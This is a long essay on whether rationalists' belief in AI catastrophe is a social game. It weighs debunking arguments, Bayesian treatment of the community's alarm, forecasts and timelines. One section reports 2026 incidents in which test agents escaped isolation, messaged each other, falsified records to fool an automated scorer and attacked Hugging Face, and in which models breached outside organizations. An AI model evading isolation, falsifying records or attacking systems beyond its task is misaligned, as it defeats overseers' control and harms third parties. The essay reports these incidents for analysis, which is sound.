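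Barak's argument about control works better for extinction than for unemployment. No choice of degree will help a 20-year-old if everyone dies in 2031, so they may as well choose one that suits a longer life. But the choice may matter a lot if AI takes over some jobs and not others, and Barak can't tell them which. He also assumes readers can do little about extinction, which anyone committed to heroic responsibility would dispute.

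### Should a worried person save for retirement?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thinks disaster is very likely if someone builds AGI soon. He nevertheless argues in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that "Normal Life is Worth Living", because a normal future could still happen and being unprepared for it will cause stress long before it arrives. He says living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but then feels empty. He advises people to have children, and not to run up debts on the assumption that the world will end before they have to repay them.

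He also tells them to save for retirement. He recalls that RAND Corporation employees, who planned for nuclear war in the 1950s, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them, though one employee, Daniel Ellsberg, lived to 92.

Suppose one person thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% every year and another thinks it is 1%. By their own estimates, the first has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of reaching year 30, and the second about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰). On those odds alone, the first seems to have little reason to save and the second plenty. But the decision also depends on the return from saving. If each can spend $1,000 now or invest it at 5% a year above inflation, the investment would grow to about $4,320 after 30 years.

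| | 5% yearly risk | 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching year 30 | 21% | 74% |
| Average value of saving $1,000, counting catastrophe as zero | $930 | $3,200 |
| The same, if an employer matches the contribution | $1,860 | $6,390 |
| No employer match, and savings matter in only a fifth of the futures without a catastrophe | $190 | $640 |

At a 5% risk, the investment growth almost cancels the danger, so the saver comes close to breaking even. With a matching contribution, saving is clearly better. The last row is for somebody who expects that AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, will probably make everyone so rich that a pension is pointless. Even at a yearly risk of only 1%, that person has a reason to spend the money now. So someone who sees a higher risk could reasonably save while someone who sees a lower risk spends.

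A dollar is worth more to a poor 70-year-old than to a comfortable 40-year-old, which favours saving. Savers also don't have to wait 30 years to use their money. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus the tax they owe, and that after a few years the tax advantages can outweigh the penalty. He values savings partly because money might buy influence at a critical moment. Savings can do this only if there is some warning, because nobody can withdraw a pension after a sudden catastrophe.

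A constant 5% annual risk is also much higher than most members' estimates, since it implies a 79% chance of catastrophe within 30 years. The summit leaders' median estimate of 25% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.4% a year, which implies an 11% chance over the same 30 years.

The figures show that a sincere believer in the danger can have a pension, though critics sometimes treat one as proof of disbelief. Mowshowitz warns against giving up one's fallback options merely to satisfy people who ask why one hasn't. He had seen this happen before, when a number of people made drastic decisions based on beliefs that one of them, Cate Hall, now admits made little physical sense. He thinks those beliefs spread because people took confidence from each other. Although he thinks disaster is likely, he asks readers to consider whether the same thing is happening again, including to their own view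 of AI.

### A minute of darkness

Many members also meet each December for the Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches that Raymond Arnold first held in New York in 2011. It usually begins cheerfully and grows darker as people put out the lights. After a moment of silence in complete darkness, the lights come back on for songs about hope and what people can do together. AI is only one of its subjects, along with winter, disease and the people who learned to survive them.

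The speech *Dying Outside, Part 2*, from the year of "Death with Dignity", shows how this works. Scott Alexander tells the story of Hal Finney, a programmer and LessWrong member who learned in 2009 that he had a fatal nerve disease. In messages included in the speech, Finney says that by 2013 he was almost completely paralysed but still writing software by moving his eyes, about fifty times more slowly than before, and he calls his life very satisfying. Max More, who led the cryonics company Alcor, wrote that Finney died in August 2014 and that Alcor's staff were preserving his body at low temperature in the hope that someone could one day revive him. Alexander says that prediction markets gave Finney a 6% chance of being revived.

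Alexander says he hates the phrase "death with dignity" and officially agrees with people such as Paul Christiano who think the chances of survival are fairly good. But he admits that on the darkest night of the year, the phrase clears the mind. He calls despair a mistake in reasoning as well as a moral failing, because it means changing your beliefs by more than the evidence supports. He contrasts this with Finney, who learned that he would die in a few years, changed his plans by the right amount, and went back to his family and his code. Alexander says he will believe in a fighting chance again in the morning. He adds that the world has produced false apocalypses for five thousand years and that this could be another.

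He ends with a passage C. S. Lewis wrote about the atomic bomb in 1948, lightly edited to remove the mention of prayer. Lewis wrote that if the bomb is coming, it should find people working, bathing the children and playing darts with their friends, not huddled together like frightened sheep. The group then blows out the last candle and sits together in the dark.

According to Randall Collins's theory, the shared mood of such an evening should strengthen people's attachment to the group and its symbols, perhaps including the danger from AI. But this speech attaches the feeling to Finney's composure and to ordinary life. Organisers could test which effect is stronger by asking people about their mood and p(doom) a week before the event and again a month later.

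## Does explaining a belief in doom show that it is mistaken?

Votes, friendships and rituals can all affect how frightened a member of the community feels. Some critics go further and argue that once such influences explain why people believe in an AI catastrophe, nobody need take the belief seriously. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

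1. Members believe that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe because believing it brings them status, excitement and company.
2. They would get these rewards whether or not a catastrophe was likely.
3. Therefore their belief is unjustified.

Showing that people believe something for a bad reason doesn't show that the belief is false, although some people conclude that it is. A person can believe something true for a bad reason, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock.

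### Testing the premises

The word "because" in the first premise is ambiguous. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) says he believes Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a student might go to a reading group for the company and find an argument there that convinces her. She would never have believed the conclusion without the company, but the argument now supports her belief.

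The first premise threatens the belief only if the rewards sustain it where the arguments alone would not. One way to check is to see whether people keep the belief when the rewards stop. Valentine and at least one of his readers gave up the habits he described and still took the danger seriously. Two cases are weak evidence about the rest of the community, and the premise is probably true of some members, but nobody has shown that it is true of most.

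The second premise is partly right. QAnon's followers enjoyed excitement and company even though the child-trafficking ring they were hunting did not exist. But social rewards can also depend on what happens. Most peak oil believers drifted away after the forecast failed, and members of LessWrong risk ridicule when the dates they forecast pass without the predicted event. The rewards for alarm probably shrink as the danger looks less real, though perhaps slowly.

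### Kekulé's dream and Bulver's mother

Even if both premises were true of every member, the conclusion would also require assuming that a belief is unjustified whenever its original cause would have produced it even if it were false. Relying on this assumption is a form of the genetic fallacy, which Erol's *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument* describes as confusing an account of something's origin with its justification. A standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. He could just as easily have dreamed of a square, but chemists have since gathered so much evidence for the ring that the dream no longer affects whether the belief is justified.

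Yudkowsky discusses this example in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). People who can't calculate all the possibilities in a chess game trust a computer's recommended move because they know how the program searches. Similarly, the source of a belief is worth considering when clear evidence is lacking. Hal Finney, the programmer whose illness Alexander described at the Solstice, suggested calling this the "genetic heuristic". But Yudkowsky says that technical arguments take priority where they exist, and that psychoanalysing the people involved is a poor way to learn about a technical question. He has an obvious interest in a rule that protects his own arguments from this kind of criticism, but that doesn't make the rule wrong.

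According to the essay, someone who loses trust in an important source should doubt every idea that came from it, and should be very suspicious if all those ideas still seem right. A member who learned the case for catastrophe from Yudkowsky and later decided he was unreliable would therefore have to re-examine each step. Rejecting the whole case would also be a mistake, because an unreliable source is sometimes right.

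C. S. Lewis, whose words about the atomic bomb ended Alexander's speech, invented a character to mock people who skip the arguments. In a 1941 essay quoted by Futility Closet (2023), five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be wrong. Lewis called this "Bulverism". The father's claim about triangles is true whatever his motive for making it.

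Lewis objected to explaining why people hold a belief before showing that it is wrong. Once someone has shown that, it is reasonable to ask why intelligent people held the belief. His objection does not apply to the half of Cegłowski's talk that addressed the argument itself, but Cegłowski's advice to walk away from people in robes is Bulver's method.

### When an irrelevant influence matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen realised that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed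 him.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like Cohen's should change someone's mind. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Such influences are so common that they cannot all make beliefs irrational, but some, such as hypnosis, are clearly harmful.

She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the evidence for it overwhelming and brings home a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her to say that, for half the participants, the video contained hidden cues that made them read the data in a particular way. They will not say which half she was in.

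She may have been in the other half and read the data correctly, and pet therapy may really work. But she should still become less confident, because there is a 50% chance that she misread the evidence. She can't reassure herself by noticing how convincing the data seem, because they would seem convincing either way.

Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. Anybody might be a brain in a vat, for example, but people have no particular reason to think they are.

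This is a much better form of debunking than Bulver's because it gives a reason to be less confident in a belief without claiming that the belief is false. To match the experimenters' email, critics of the community need evidence that social rewards have probably changed members' estimates. It isn't enough to say that members might enjoy being alarmed. Suppose a member puts the risk at 50%, then learns that there is an even chance that her friends' influence raised her estimate from 20%. She should move to about 35%, halfway between the two. If their influence might have moved her estimate in either direction, she should trust it less, but she may not know whether to raise or lower it.

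Cohen's case closely resembles that of a student who could have joined either a rationalist reading group or a machine-learning laboratory where nobody worries about extinction. If she thinks both places were equally good at teaching people to judge such questions, and that each would have given her its own view, she has reason to doubt the view she ended up with. She cannot argue that the laboratory is worse because it overlooks the danger, since whether there is a danger is what she is trying to judge. She could point to independent evidence, such as the reading group's better record of forecasting AI progress or a leader at the laboratory whose students agree with everything he says. Vavova allows Cohen a similar defence. If Harvard's professors had been far more charismatic than Oxford's, he could reasonably have suspected that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed.

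According to Vavova, White thinks that learning about an irrelevant influence matters only because it reveals that other intelligent people disagree. He also distrusts any demand that people show on independent grounds that their reasoning is reliable. Nobody can do this for all their beliefs at once, so the demand leads to doubting everything. Vavova answers that her principle requires no such proof in advance and applies only when someone has positive reason to suspect a mistake. She also argues that an irrelevant influence can be a problem even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into agreement, anyone who found out would still have reason to worry.

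With AI, the two views lead to similar advice for now, because many informed people disagree. A member who followed White would want to know why the AI researchers in Grace's survey saw so much less risk than the leaders at the 2026 summit, even allowing for differences between the questions. A member who followed Vavova would also ask whether the community's rewards had affected her judgement. The advice would differ if the researchers came to share the community's view, because their agreement would remove most of White's worry but would not show that the original members had judged well.

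Many influences on a belief are worrying but not serious enough to justify giving it up. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give people a practical reason to address the worry. A member could start by asking a well-informed outsider to attack the weakest step in the argument for catastrophe.

### What the community's alarm is worth as evidence

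Most people have not studied the arguments about AI in detail, so they have to decide how far to trust the community's warning, much as they would a chess computer's recommendation. Their trust should depend on how much more likely the community would be to raise the alarm if the danger were real than if it were not.

An outsider might start by giving a 10% chance that the danger is real. She thinks the community would be alarmed with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the danger is real in 100, and the community is alarmed in 90 of those. It is also alarmed in 540 of the 900 worlds where the danger is not real. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 630 worlds where the community is alarmed, or about 14%, so the alarm raises her estimate by only about 4 percentage points.

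If she thinks the community would be equally alarmed whether or not the danger was real, its alarm is not evidence either way, and her estimate stays at 10%. The alarm would count against the danger only if the community were more likely to be alarmed when there was nothing to fear, and members' enjoyment of the subject gives no reason to expect that.

The game claim can still lower the estimate of someone who trusted the community too much. Say he started at 10% and thought the community would be alarmed with probability 0.9 if the danger were real but only 0.1 if it were not. Hearing the alarm would have moved him to 50%. If he then learned that the community would have been equally alarmed either way, he should return to 10%. This large drop only removes the weight he had mistakenly given to the alarm. To go below 10%, he would need a reason to think that AI is safe.

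An easily alarmed community also provides better evidence when it is calm. With the outsider's original figures, the community is calm in 10 of the dangerous worlds and 360 of the safe ones, so its calm would lower her estimate from 10% to just under 3%. For the same reason, a reassuring result deserves extra attention when it comes from a member who had more to gain by sounding worried.

These calculations treat the community as a single alarm that is either on or off, but its members also publish arguments. Readers who can follow those arguments should judge them directly and should not then count the community's alarm as fully separate evidence.

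Even when readers judge arguments directly, motive can still affect which questions get studied. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a scientist at a drug company who works carefully and honestly to prove that a new drug does not cause one particular side effect. His result is correct, but nearly all the effort has gone into that question, and the drug may have another side effect that nobody looked for. A community that spends years thinking about how AI could kill everyone may likewise produce sound arguments on that subject but neglect the ways things could go well. Readers can partly correct for this by seeking out the best work of people who would prefer the opposite answer.

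### Motives for dismissing the danger

People who dismiss the danger may also have motives for their view. Employees of AI companies may want to protect the value of their shares. A professor of machine learning may not want to believe that the field is dangerous, and almost anyone would rather hear that the future is safe. Rejecting their view because of these motives is as much a case of Bulverism as rejecting a belief in doom because the believer finds it thrilling.

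The same calculation works for reassurance. Suppose the probability that an AI company would publicly call its plans safe is 0.99 if they are safe and 0.95 if they are not. Its reassurance would lower a 10% estimate of the chance that they are unsafe only to about 9.6%. A warning would have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 in those two cases, and would raise the estimate to about 36%. But companies may also benefit from warnings, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. The more a company would benefit regardless of the real danger, the weaker its warning is as evidence.

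Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how people decide that their opponents are biased. A bad method is to start from one's own view and reason that, since the opponents are wrong but just as clever and well informed, they must be biased. Sceptics use this method if they reason that doom is absurd, so believers must be playing a game, as do believers who reason that the danger is obvious, so sceptics must be in denial. The method would allow anyone to dismiss anyone, including people who know much more than they do.

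It is better to identify something known to distort judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example about a school music contest. You think Kirsten played better than Aksel, but the man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is right. You would have less reason to discount it if he were also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Studying bias might help rationalists in a similar way, but it would be unwise to assume so. Ballantyne cites psychologists who are pessimistic about people's ability to correct their own biases, even when those people are psychologists who know the research.

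People also tend to notice bias in others more than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. They judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, although most biases cannot be felt. Disagreement makes people see more bias in others. In an experiment with American and Canadian students, those who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw more self-interested bias in him than supporters of the decision did.

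Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement while her reasoning still seems perfectly good to her, so she needs an oxygen detector and can't rely on rechecking her fuel calculations. A member who looks inward and finds no thrill, or a sceptic who finds no complacency, has therefore learned little about their own bias. Either would learn more from an outside check, such as a record of their past predictions.

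Ballantyne thinks it is reasonable to discount researchers who take oil-industry money and deny human-caused climate change. The evidence against them is compelling, and it is easy to see how the money could affect their judgement. The financial motives in AI are just as easy to see, but the evidence about catastrophe is far less settled, so someone's salary is a weaker reason to discount their view. People who earn a living from AI safety can also face the same accusation of bias when they make it against others.

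### Could critics say this about any cause?

Defenders of the community can reply that almost any cause could be called a social game. Cancer charities, churches, trade unions and campaigns against slavery have all given their members friends, status and a sense of purpose. Few volunteers would stay for long in a group that offered none of these. We therefore cannot tell whether a cause is mistaken from the fact that its members gain socially.

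This is a good reply to someone who has shown only that the rewards exist, but it doesn't show that the community's judgement is sound. Perhaps every cause exaggerates, and people should discount all of them. If they discounted each one equally, concern about AI would keep its rank among the others.

Outsiders can check the claims of some charitable causes more easily than others. Hospitals and government statisticians count cancer deaths, so people don't have to trust a charity's volunteers to know that cancer kills. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so outsiders have to rely more on the judgement of people who have studied the question, and anything that distorts that judgement does more damage.

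The game claim is informative about rationalists in particular only if it predicts behaviour that would be unlikely in a sincere and careful group. For example, it could predict that their beliefs will not respond properly to evidence. A careful forecaster cannot expect upcoming news to raise her estimate on average. In the outsider's example, there was a 63% chance that the community would be alarmed, raising the estimate to about 14%, and a 37% chance that it would be calm, lowering the estimate to just under 3%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average to the original 10%.

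If an impressive new AI system would make a member more worried, a disappointing one should make them at least slightly less worried. Someone who would be equally alarmed by either result is not learning from them. Researchers could ask members to write down in advance which results would raise their estimates of the risk, which would lower them, and by how much. A few increases in a row would prove little, because bad news sometimes comes in runs, but it would be hard to justify never lowering an estimate after results that should have lowered it.

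The game claim could also predict that members' alarm will depend more on their audience than on events. For example, they might raise their risk estimates after a frightening post becomes popular but barely change them in response to safety test results. Researchers could compare the estimates the same people give to donors, to employers and in an anonymous survey in the same week. The questions would have to cover the same outcome by the same date, since an AI takeover need not mean extinction. If members then told donors 50% but answered 20% in the survey, new evidence about AI would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

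## Does evidence from outside the community justify the urgency?

An outsider who distrusts the community's alarm can look for evidence elsewhere, but independent evidence is harder to find than it sounds, because rationalists and effective altruists founded, funded or staff many of the organisations that study AI risk. Those organisations may be right, but agreement among several that share funders and friends is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups. Showing that the danger is large, that it is near, and that people can reduce it also requires different evidence for each claim.

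### What AI systems did in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the danger, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments commissioned the series after a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the content. The report makes no policy recommendations, as the Australian Government (2026) notes in *International AI safety report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the work. He came to the subject from academic computer science, not from LessWrong. He has warned publicly about AI since 2023, so he didn't start out neutral, but few large studies in this field are more independent of the rationalist community.

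According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a third-party summary, the experts concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether but were improving in the relevant areas. Models were also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release.

Five months later, OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It was running a test that required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag" that proves they succeeded. OpenAI had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. It had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly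 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the flags within hours, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the records. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small-scale falsifications. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but joined it anyway.

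METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the investigators independent. They are independent of OpenAI but not of the community. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, used to work at Open Philanthropy, and another, Ryan Greenblatt, works at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes. In the LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader thought these terms far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as American air-crash investigators.

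The central facts don't depend on METR. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models got around their isolation and compromised both companies' systems, though OpenAI had good commercial reasons to play this down. At the end of July, Anthropic admitted that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches went back to April, that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

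These incidents support one step in the argument for catastrophe, that developers can't reliably give a system the goals they intend. They are much weaker evidence that such systems will try to take power. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

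### Is the theory of doom testable?

Some critics say there is no evidence for the theory that connects AIs cheating on tests to AIs killing everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three used to work at Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, so they know the community well. They also have a financial interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI.

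Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives an AI system strange preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, which often shapes values in predictable ways. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

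Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory fits any result, since a friendly chatbot might only be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of real misbehaviour, including a model that cheated at coding and another that became antisemitic. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do these things too, so such cases are not a sign of alien motives.

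Last, they dispute the claim that humanity will get only one try. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct faults. They think this is how developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that critics dismiss demonstrations in weaker ones as artificial. Another thought the dispute about alien motives was irrelevant, because a human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough.

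The attack on Hugging Face came eight months after the essay and partly supports each side. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly, as one of the most plausible risks. The attack was an elaborate case of it, and people survived it and could learn from it. But the agents didn't need alien motives to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task. The essay's optimism also depends on developers correcting each fault before they build something much stronger. Its complaint about untestable theories works well against confident claims about superintelligence, but less well against the claim that companies can't yet control the systems they already have.

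### Putting a number on the danger

Estimates of the danger by people outside the community vary enormously. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites two studies of forecasters. Hanania's post *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which Mechanize sponsored, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a project in which AI programs make the forecasts.

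| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median 2.1% |
| The same superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated | Median 10%; middle half 1–25% |
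| AI forecasting programs | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| The same programs | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made them famous, is involved in the project with AI programs. He also helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study of superforecasters. The institute has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, so a funder worried about AI paid for some of the most reassuring figures in the table. The AI experts in the institute's study were much more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimates were about 12% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction.

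Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, both critics of the community's approach, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such probability estimates. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, readers would ask for evidence, yet people accept a p(doom) because a percentage looks like the result of a method. They think that no validated model supports these estimates, and that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty.

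Their criticism applies to low estimates like 0.38% as much as to high ones like 10%, so a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. One of Hanania's readers argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same response, since either is far too high a chance of extinction. Another pointed out that some forecasters may give low figures because they expect governments to restrict AI. If so, those figures don't support an argument against restrictions, because the forecasters would expect a higher risk without them.

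### How near is it?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives some of the best evidence against imminent AGI. The institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance that it happens by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), a date that is far from imminent but well within the lifetime of today's students.

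In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains why this takes so long. After a laboratory invents a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to adopt them, and institutions have to change their rules and habits. Each stage also reveals things that people working on the earlier stages need to know. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours because it could practise against itself, while Waymo's self-driving cars took many years because the company had to test every improvement on real roads.

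Narayanan had not changed his view by 2026. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he calls existential threats a valid concern but still expects AI's effects to take decades. *The newsletter at a glance*, a list of his and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues had tested this in July by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

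The comparison with electricity is more convincing about jobs and growth than about loss of control. Hospitals and courts will take years to adopt AI, however capable it becomes. But according to OpenAI, the July attack was driven mainly by a research model it had never released, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation would have stopped the attack, and that isolating a dangerous system is ordinary engineering.

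People who run AI companies expect much shorter timelines. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still distancing himself from the community's tone. He criticised "doomerism" for language that reminded him of religion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though he also thought real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems are helping to build their successors. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet.

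Amodei is not a fully independent witness. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to rationalist causes, led Anthropic's first large investment round. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and some people saw his warning as advertising. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues instead that warnings invite restrictions that would hurt a company about to sell shares. Amodei's change of mind is more informative than his position. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, and he names the later events that persuaded him to slow down.

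He linked his plan to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies from July 2026. Unlike most forecasters, employees see unreleased systems. But the ones who worry most are the most likely to sign, so the letter can't show how common their view is.

Some of the people now giving early dates have no obvious tie to LessWrong. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had announced that "superintelligence is arriving". It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, as saying that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Paul Christiano is much closer to the community, and LessWrong readers knew him for disagreeing with Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a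 "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction of these predictions from their speed. He distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. A reader can accept the direction of all three and still expect each step to take much longer than supporters of the claims do. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third, which is the one Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute.

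### Is doom always just ahead?

Valentine proposed a checkpoint in 2028 to detect whether the community's predicted dates keep receding. The same forecasters have answered similar questions several times, so anyone can compare their dates over time.

| Forecast | Dates given | Change in date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines beat humans at every task (AI Impacts surveys) | 2061 (in 2016); 2060 (in 2022); 2047 (in 2023) | 14 years earlier | 45 years, then 24 |
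| Metaculus forecasters: first general AI system | About 2070 (in 2020); 2031 (in late 2024); October 2032 (in July 2026) | Much earlier, then slightly later | 50 years, then 6 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AGI | End of 2027 (in mid-2024); end of 2028 (in June 2025); about 2030 (in November 2025) | 2–3 years later | 3½ years, then 4–5 |
| Amodei: earliest date for "powerful AI" | 2026 (in October 2024); about 2028 (in January 2026) | About 2 years later | Just over 1 year, then 2 |
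| AI Futures Project: AI that can replace a laboratory's researchers | 2027 (in the April 2025 scenario); 2027 (in November 2026) | None | About 2 years, then 14 months at most |

Metaculus is a public forecasting site. AI Impacts grew out of the rationalist community, but it surveyed AI researchers in general. Amodei's January date comes from Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, and the AI Futures Project's latest date comes from Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*.

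The two large groups of forecasters moved their dates much earlier, which is the opposite of what Valentine suspected. His suspicion fits Kokotajlo's forecasts up to the end of 2025 and Amodei's up to January 2026, since neither man's predicted wait had become shorter. Amodei's forecast is also hard to refute, because he said only that powerful AI *could* arrive by the date he gave.

In early 2026 Kokotajlo's team graded the predictions that "AI 2027" had made for 2025. The team found that progress on the things it could measure was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that rate, something the scenario expected after 24 months would take about 37. Then AI progress sped up, and by November the team again expected the key milestone in 2027. The team moved its dates later after slow results and earlier after fast ones, as careful forecasters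 should. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the November forecast will have been wrong.

Other people have mostly made the opposite error and underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd is a prominent effective altruist who had predicted fast progress, though he found that he had underestimated it too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has less to gain from this conclusion, also says that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This supports moving its 2050 date earlier, but not all the way to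 2027.

Someone who has predicted AI's abilities well may not predict its effects as well. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Cleo Nardo reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicting the years up to 2026. His technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves, but most of his predictions about politics and culture, which also affect whether AI causes a catastrophe, did not.

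### Can people reduce the danger?

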